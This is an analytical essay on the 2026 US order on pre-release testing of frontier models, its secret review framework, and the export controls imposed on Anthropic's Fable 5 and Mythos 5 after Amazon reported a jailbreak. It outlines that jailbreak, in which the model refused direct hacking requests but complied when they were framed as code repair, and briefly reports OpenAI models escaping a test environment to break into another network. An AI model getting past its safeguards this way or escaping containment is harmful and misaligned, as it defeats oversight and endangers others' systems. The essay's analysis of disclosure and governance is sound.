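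None of these accounts explains why Trump changed his mind again. Pressure from his supporters may have contributed. Days before the cancelled signing, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release.

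### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things in consultation with the White House and Commerce.

The first is a classified process for testing what the order calls models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

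The second is a voluntary framework, designed "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the government is seeking to widen access to these models as well as to inspect them.

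Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though many press reports describe it as a review before public release. It also notes that the order does not specify how long the partners have the model before its public release. A developer that wanted to launch on September 1 and give its partners two weeks with the model first would have to hand it to the government by July 19 to allow the full 30 days. If the partners' stage lasted three months, the developer would have to do so in early May. The order also does not define a trusted partner, and it would permit a developer and the government to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

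Supporters of the order most often cite Section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This prevents an agency from citing Section 3 as its authority to demand a licence, but not from using a power it already has under another law. Under Section 5, the order does not impair any authority the law gives an agency, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Commerce therefore did not contradict the words of the order when it put Anthropic's models under export controls ten days later, and Anthropic could not have sued under Section 3(c).

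Just Security argues that the White House gave up little by including the disclaimer. The order invokes no specific statute, and the courts would have quickly stopped a permit system without a plausible statutory basis. A voluntary arrangement needs no such basis, so it is easier for the White House to create and harder to challenge.

### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, dates their edits to late July. But Semafor reported on the morning of August 4 that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had seen an earlier draft but not the final version, or if different employees handled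 the draft and the final version.

Later that day officials held staff-level meetings on the framework at the White House. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. Google also attended, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan reports that the participants agreed to the arrangement, but a source told her that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Forlini was not sure the text was final.

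What outsiders know of the contents comes from people who were briefed and spoke anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the review the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
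- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.

As reported, this definition differs from the order's, which is based on hacking skills. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons or many other threats. Nolan reads the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If he is right, the limits would fill a gap in many earlier proposals, which didn't cover what companies do with their models before release, but they could also stop a company from using its best model in its own research for a month.

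The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico about the exemption (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The text also reportedly says that it should not be interpreted as restricting open models once their developers have released them. The exemption spares smaller companies a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the next day that officials had told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

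The White House has not fully explained why it is keeping the text private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and does not require the government to publish either. A White House official told Axios that just because a document was unclassified did not mean the administration would share it with everyone. Some of the secrecy is clearly justified, since a published threshold might let a developer train a model to score just below it, and details of the security arrangements could help thieves. These reasons do not apply to the basic procedure, including who reviews a model, what a developer must hand over and what happens if it declines. Semafor reported that the administration also told companies it would host a public event later in August to promote the framework, which makes it harder to argue that the whole subject was too sensitive to discuss.

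### Requests for the text

Published accounts do not list any members of Congress among those briefed on August 4. In a letter dated August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network without being told to. But the senators argued that customers will turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether an American one will remain available, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 controls.

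The letter asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. The seventh asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to modify a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls or another penalty if the developer does not comply. The senators also asked how officials record such demands. Another question asked what notice, chance to present evidence and appeal an affected company would get. The senators wanted Congress to replace the arrangement with a public framework in law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

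To obtain the document itself, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group had asked in August for information about the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. In a court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director's office as replying that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".

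Twenty-eight organisations sent Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework. Their main complaints were that the public could not hold officials to account for rules it could not read, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would entrench them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) likewise reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

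CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released the framework. Officials could have revised it since then without outsiders noticing, because there is no public version to compare it with.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

Defenders of the order see it as light and flexible. BGR called it "a workable starting point". Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing between the cancellation and the signing, thought the May draft was about as modest as a federal response could be. They admitted that participating companies would ship later than others and that a voluntary programme can become mandatory, but thought the danger from models that can hack justified these drawbacks. The flexibility is an advantage because the NSA can raise its threshold as ordinary models improve, whereas a threshold in a statute could be out of date within months.

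Frazier and Rozenshtein criticized the process, writing that American AI policy would remain "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last" as long as a few calls could undo weeks of negotiation between agencies. Companies are entitled to lobby a president, and nobody has alleged that Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg threatened him. But the officials and companies on the other side had no chance to answer because they did not know about the calls. A formal rulemaking would have put the objections on record and given everyone else time to reply.

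The president signed a very similar order twelve days later, which somewhat weakens this criticism. If policy had depended on the last caller, the order might have been abandoned. The draft's opponents visibly gained a short delay and a shorter review, though the published accounts do not show whether the calls, the agencies or other companies caused the review to be shortened. Still, cutting the government's access to the most capable models by 60 days is a substantial change, and no official publicly explained the choice of 30 days.

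Sacks and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fear that the review will become licensing in practice. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything from the Biden administration. Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that if the order had been abandoned, the government would still have been involved through what Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calls an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials get access through back channels on terms that vary from case to case. The White House had limited the distribution of Mythos before there was any order, which supports their point. But a framework that nobody outside the process can read does little to replace the back channels, so Thierer's objection to the secrecy is stronger than Sacks's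 objection to having a review at all.

Just Security raises the less familiar objection that the leading companies may be willing participants. They have invested heavily in AI and would benefit from a system that lets them and the White House decide who gets new models first. On this view, the concern is for companies outside the arrangement. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, which suggests that at least some lawyers expected the designation to be valuable. This could explain OpenAI's support, but a simpler explanation fits equally well. The company may have thought its models were dangerous enough to need outside testing, or preferred written terms to unpredictable intervention.

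### Secrecy and the ability to refuse

A company can refuse freely only if it knows the consequences of refusing. The order's text sets no penalty for refusal. But a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). After June 12, companies also had a recent example of what could happen to a model that officials considered unsafe.

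A public text could reduce this uncertainty. Google DeepMind can quote the promise in its British memorandum that taking part will not affect its bids for government work, and journalists and members of Parliament can object if officials break it. The American framework reportedly includes an assurance to developers of open models that it does not restrict those models after release. No published account mentions a similar assurance for developers of closed models who decline a review. The framework may contain one, but a promise that only the companies and the White House can read is much less useful than a public one to a company in a dispute with the White House.

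The vague definitions have a similar effect. A developer might decide that its new model is not state-of-the-art and launch it without a review. If officials disagree, the developer can't cite a published definition to show that it acted reasonably. It is safer to ask the government first, even about models the framework was not meant to cover.

The shorter window, which industry wanted, also makes refusal less likely. Suppose that each day of delay costs a developer $1 million and that a government bar on the model would cost it $300 million. A developer that cares only about expected cost would take part in a 90-day review if it thought refusing carried more than a 30 percent chance of a bar. For a 30-day review, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Because the shorter review is less burdensome, a vaguer fear of a bar is enough to make the developer comply. Limits on the developer's own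 use of the model would make taking part more expensive and raise the threshold again.

Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining. That would hardly be a free choice either, and these companies cannot tell whether officials will regard it as a refusal.

Secrecy means a developer can decline without customers or the press finding out, and officials can accept its answer without looking weak. This would help a company that feared bad publicity but not one that feared the government, because the officials who run the review would know who had declined.

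## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order. Amazon's warning and the export controls followed within three days.

### The release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past the classifiers would most likely reach only harmless material.

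Jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, vary a lot in how much they matter. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one may work for a single kind of task. Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that narrow ones were probably unavoidable. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the model's documentation as showing that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

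An administration official later complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The complaint is accurate, but it applies to every frontier model on the market, as Anthropic had said at launch.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times before launching Fable 5 and that they did not object. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. Officials said the company had failed to "honor" the June order. It is unclear what Anthropic should have done to honor it, since agencies had not yet set up the voluntary review. But The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that releasing the model without waiting for the review probably added to officials' frustration.

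### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave several Claude models software with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

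A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris thinks Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Defenders need a model that finds, repairs and tests, which she calls "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

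Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer, but she said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

Moussouris's account may slightly understate the findings. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may still be consistent with her account, because a script that tests a security patch often has to attempt the attack the patch should stop. Anthropic also later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so a partial fix was possible. As Moussouris had predicted, however, the classifier also interrupts harmless coding more often.

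Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the findings were modest. According to GeekWire, he thought Amazon had shown Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". David Sacks, the White House adviser who had helped to delay the June order, disagreed. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

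Moussouris and Morris disagree with Sacks partly because they judged what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while he was considering what else someone might get from a model with Mythos's abilities. Running the same test on other companies' models would have shown whether Fable 5 posed any special danger, but Moussouris lists only Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, which are all Anthropic models.

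### Thursday's calls and Friday's deadline

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, gives the most detailed account of how the finding reached the government. They report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, according to two sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy was on a call with White House officials that both sides had arranged earlier to discuss something else. He brought up the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the threat to the financial system.

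Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all developers.

Axios reports that Amazon shared its findings with officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening and on Friday morning. GeekWire's account of the same reporting counts Amazon as one of at least five companies. According to The Decoder, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting of senior White House officials.

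Officials spent much of Friday on the phone with Anthropic. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, lists Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick among those who spoke to Amodei. According to Nolan, Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

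An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat". Anthropic did not take them down, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had decided to cut off access and that President Trump signed off soon afterwards.

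### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | How officials learned of the jailbreak | What they asked Anthropic to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Herrera and Nolan) | Jassy raised it on a call about another subject | Fix the jailbreak or remove the models, with a 90-minute deadline |
| Politico's source, cited by Nolan | The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | Not covered |
| Amazon's statement | Governments often seek its counsel; it does not share details | Not covered |
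| Sacks (Tom's Hardware) | A trusted partner came forward | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model; Amodei refused |
| Officials (Axios, Bracy) | Amazon's findings | Pull the model, after hours of "begging" |
| Anthropic and people close to it (Axios, Anthropic) | Someone shared one potential jailbreak with the government | Take both models down in 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |

It is unclear whether officials asked Amazon for its view of Fable 5 after the launch or Jassy volunteered the information. Both could be true if officials had made a general request and Jassy answered it on a call about something else. Fortune's sources were familiar with Amazon, which had reason to present the contact as accidental after its warning led to the shutdown of two models from a company it part-owned. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*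 (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models. Amazon's remark that governments seek its counsel could be true even if Jassy spoke first, because the government was asking for the information once the White House officials had sent him to Bessent.

The accounts also differ on what officials wanted. By Friday afternoon, "fix or withdraw" was in effect a demand to withdraw the models, because Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. When it later did so with the government's help, getting the controls lifted took more than two weeks. Anthropic may have had more of a choice in the morning, if officials were already asking for a fix by then.

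A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company said Anthropic had not refused to resolve the matter. Amodei could have refused to take the model down but been willing to discuss a fix, and officials who wanted it offline first might have taken that as a flat refusal. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

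The timing is easier to reconcile. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's side said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and Amodei spent some of that time arguing with officials, so there was time for hours of pleading without any earlier warning. The real conflict is with the official who told Axios that talks had begun early on Friday. Even then, officials could have discussed a jailbreak in the morning without describing it as a threat to national security. (The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the letter, which does not fit the times in Axios' account.)

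Anthropic's complaint that it got no details is also narrower than it sounds. If Fortune is right, Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and its executives discussed it with officials on Friday. But Anthropic did not have the government's reasoning. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which report had prompted the order. Anthropic could use Amazon's findings to dispute how serious the flaw was, but it could not respond to a reason that officials had not given.

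### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon is a cloud partner, an investor, a competitor and a government supplier, and these roles give it different reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

Amazon resells Anthropic's models and was one of the first companies to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, so its security staff had more experience with these models than most outsiders. This is a reason to take the finding seriously. Amazon's commercial interest as a host is mixed, because it loses sales when a model becomes unavailable but could be blamed if someone used its service for an attack.

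Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes the warning more credible only if Jassy expected the warning to hurt Amazon, since people usually trust a statement more when it harms the speaker. Amazon has already put $13 billion or more into Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and plans to add as much as $20 billion. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy foresaw export controls, though he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. If he expected officials only to ask Anthropic for a fix, he would have seen little risk to Amazon in giving the warning, and the investment would be weak evidence of how serious he thought the flaw was.

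Amazon also develops its own AI models, called Nova, and a company can gain when a competitor's product leaves the market, which is a reason to discount its warning somewhat. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that every developer's models concerned him, which would suggest that he wasn't singling out one competitor. But that detail also comes from the sources familiar with Amazon.

Finally, Amazon sells computing services to government agencies. It could lose a lot of trust if it kept quiet about a flaw and an attack followed, and it risks much less by reporting something that turns out to be minor. Amazon therefore had reason to report even a modest finding, so its report is weak evidence of danger.

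Amazon's interests do not affect whether the jailbreak works, since other testers can repeat the experiment. They matter more for decisions that a repeat test cannot check, such as which company's models to examine, whether to go to officials and how alarming to sound. The government could have addressed most of this problem by having CAISI try the technique on several companies' models before acting. Published accounts of that Friday do not mention such a test.

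### A private call and ordinary vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers customarily report software flaws through a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and waits for a fix before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally allows 90 days, and much less if attackers are already using the flaw. When a maker does not respond, or a flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can step in.

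Fortune reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, which would have been the usual way to start. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that the timing is unclear. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to the White House, so if Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before officials heard about it.

Telling a government about a flaw does not necessarily break the custom, especially if the flaw could endanger banks or power grids. But someone who finds a problem and believes it affects the whole industry would normally try to reach every maker, directly or through a coordinator. Although Jassy reportedly believed this problem was industry-wide, officials pursued it only with Anthropic. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

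In ordinary disclosure, the finder and the maker also work from the same evidence. Here Amazon gave officials a written account of its findings, and the officials then described the problem to Anthropic orally. Outside experts had even less information. Bracy reports that nearly 80 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, and Kahn later put the number at about 100. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. The letter therefore shows how much security professionals value these models, but it does little to confirm or refute Amazon's findings.

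A software maker also normally gets time to reproduce the flaw and dispute its severity. Anthropic could only make its case by telephone, to officials who already regarded Amazon's findings as proof. Comparing 90 days with 90 minutes is not quite fair to the government, though, because software makers need months partly to write a patch and get it onto their customers' machines. Anthropic could switch off a model on its own servers within hours, as it did that night. A short deadline for a temporary pause would be reasonable if someone were already using the jailbreak to cause harm.

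According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Nolan adds that the evidence was unclear. The updated story, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), says only that officials suspected such a group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. If officials did have evidence of an attack, it was the most useful thing they could have told Anthropic, both to justify the deadline and to help the company find the intruder.

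The custom does not fit AI models perfectly, because a patch can remove a software flaw but nobody knows how to remove every jailbreak. The industry also has no agreed way of deciding which jailbreaks matter. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process that would take in reports, reproduce them, try the same technique on other models and match the government's response to the risk. It would rate each jailbreak on four things:

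- how many kinds of request it works for;
- whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks;
- how dangerous the output is, compared with what people can already get elsewhere;
- how many people could use it.

By Moussouris's and Anthropic's accounts, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for range and danger, but fairly high for ease of use because the basic approach takes little skill. Sacks would presumably rate the danger much higher. The tests behind the rating could help settle that disagreement, though the rating alone would not. Anthropic has since begun drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks to it. A chief executive could still phone the Treasury secretary, but the secretary would have somewhere to send the finding before acting on it.

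### Whether the call caused the controls

Many accounts treat Jassy's warning as the cause of the crackdown. Constantin (2026) makes the claim in the headline, *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that his concerns "instigated" the letter. The timing supports this, since Fable 5 was on the market for two days without any controls and the letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke.

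But some officials had wanted controls earlier. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign telecommunications firm with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off the firm, and a source close to Anthropic said it did so without any threat of controls. The episode still left officials distrustful of how Anthropic chose who got the model.

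Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. The caution is fair, but the White House's account to Axios supports the story's main point that officials were considering controls before Amazon called. The claim about the NSA has less support because it rests on the Post's anonymous sources.

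The scope of the controls also suggests that the jailbreak was not the only reason for them. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the controls also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. They also applied only to foreign nationals, although an American could use the jailbreak just as easily. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fixing one jailbreak would not have addressed that concern. Sacks gave a different account, saying the administration wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Officials may also have chosen export controls simply because they could impose them quickly.

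Anthropic's conduct on Friday may also have mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Others blamed bad relations, and one said the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute. Officials also reportedly objected to Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris, whom they saw as a "radical Democrat". That decision is unlikely to have helped bring on the controls, because Axios describes the complaint as adding to the tension after the models had gone offline. Kahn, however, takes Axios' reporting to suggest that it might have.

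The calls from other companies make it harder to say what would have happened if Jassy had said nothing. CNAS says researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable 5. If they had done so independently, officials might have acted within days anyway. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the other callers may have been repeating what they had heard about Amazon's. In that case, the six calls gave officials little evidence beyond Amazon's research.

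The call probably explains why the controls came on June 12, since the NSA's reported pressure had still not produced any two days after Fable 5 launched. But the earlier distrust over Mythos better explains why officials were ready to impose such broad controls within a day of hearing about a disputed flaw. The claim that one call caused the crackdown is therefore too strong.

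## The export-control letter to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

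Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's legal ground in the letter was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He did not explain what had created that risk. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI regulation, read the letter before it was public and called it "mostly a bunch of legalese" (Bullock (2026), in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*).

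### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its export bureau sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls are public rules that apply to every exporter. An is-informed letter is a quicker, private alternative:

1. The bureau decides that certain transactions in a certain item carry a risk that the regulations name, such as diversion to a weapons programme or an intelligence service.
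2. It writes to one company that it now needs a licence for those transactions. The duty starts at once, without public notice or comment.
3. The company stops the transactions or applies for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications alongside Commerce.
4. If the company goes ahead without a licence, it breaks the law. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.
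5. The bureau can later narrow the letter, withdraw it, or replace it with a public rule.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern specific buyers, and public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia learned by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and Commerce published a general rule six weeks later. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

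### Why everyone lost access

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For individuals, "foreign person" means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Showing controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to Canada. Normally this matters only if an export to Canada would need a licence. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every country, so it covered Canadian and British engineers as well as Chinese ones.

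Customers lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a hurried check caught 99 percent of those, a million would still get through, and each could be a violation. Restricting the models to American companies would not have worked either, because those companies employ foreign nationals.

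Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for a few customers whose staff it could verify. Reddie, a Berkeley researcher, suggests that the complete shutdown "may also serve a political purpose" (Reddie 2026, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). But the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised shutting everything down for legal reasons alone.

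### Whether using a model is an export

The order could lawfully apply to ordinary users only if a model counts as controlled technology and using it over the internet counts as receiving that technology. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that whether export controls apply depends on what Commerce was controlling: the model's weights, its outputs or any access to it.

Model weights fit export law best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the jailbreak.

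Outputs do reach the user, and the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as technology. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also did not identify the controlled items that the models would help to develop. An argument based on outputs would more naturally support an order to withhold certain answers from foreigners, and Anthropic's classifiers already tried to withhold dangerous answers from everyone. To justify blocking all access, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers were inadequate,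 which is why the dispute about Amazon's jailbreak mattered legally.

Access is the hardest of the three to fit into the regulations. A "release" has to reveal the underlying technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, but not the weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau needs new authority. The government could reply that a bill can clarify an existing power, and that one chamber's vote does not change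 the meaning of a 2018 law.

Commerce's best argument on this point concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model gives it some of what the weights would. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run, which the regulations exclude from the deemed-export rule. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code, but the regulations do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation is similarly indirect. The analogy is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much easier on a large scale, and the officials who wrote the rule for object code were not thinking about distillation.

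The essay also suggests that Anthropic might use an exception for software that is already widely available. That defence is awkward to combine with the access argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not really distributed it to them. A lawyer could make both arguments in the alternative, but the access argument seems stronger.

### The military-intelligence ground

One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some support for finding such a risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence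 for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Lutnick also identified no military-intelligence use that the models would support.

The word "diversion" gives the government's position some support. Intelligence services can use front companies and accounts in third countries, so a ban on users in China would not stop a Chinese officer who signed up from Singapore. Anthropic's inability to verify nationality strengthens this argument. But the argument does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's British or Canadian engineers, whose identities the company knew. It would also justify restricting Americans, since an intelligence service could use an American's account.

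### What procedure Commerce owed

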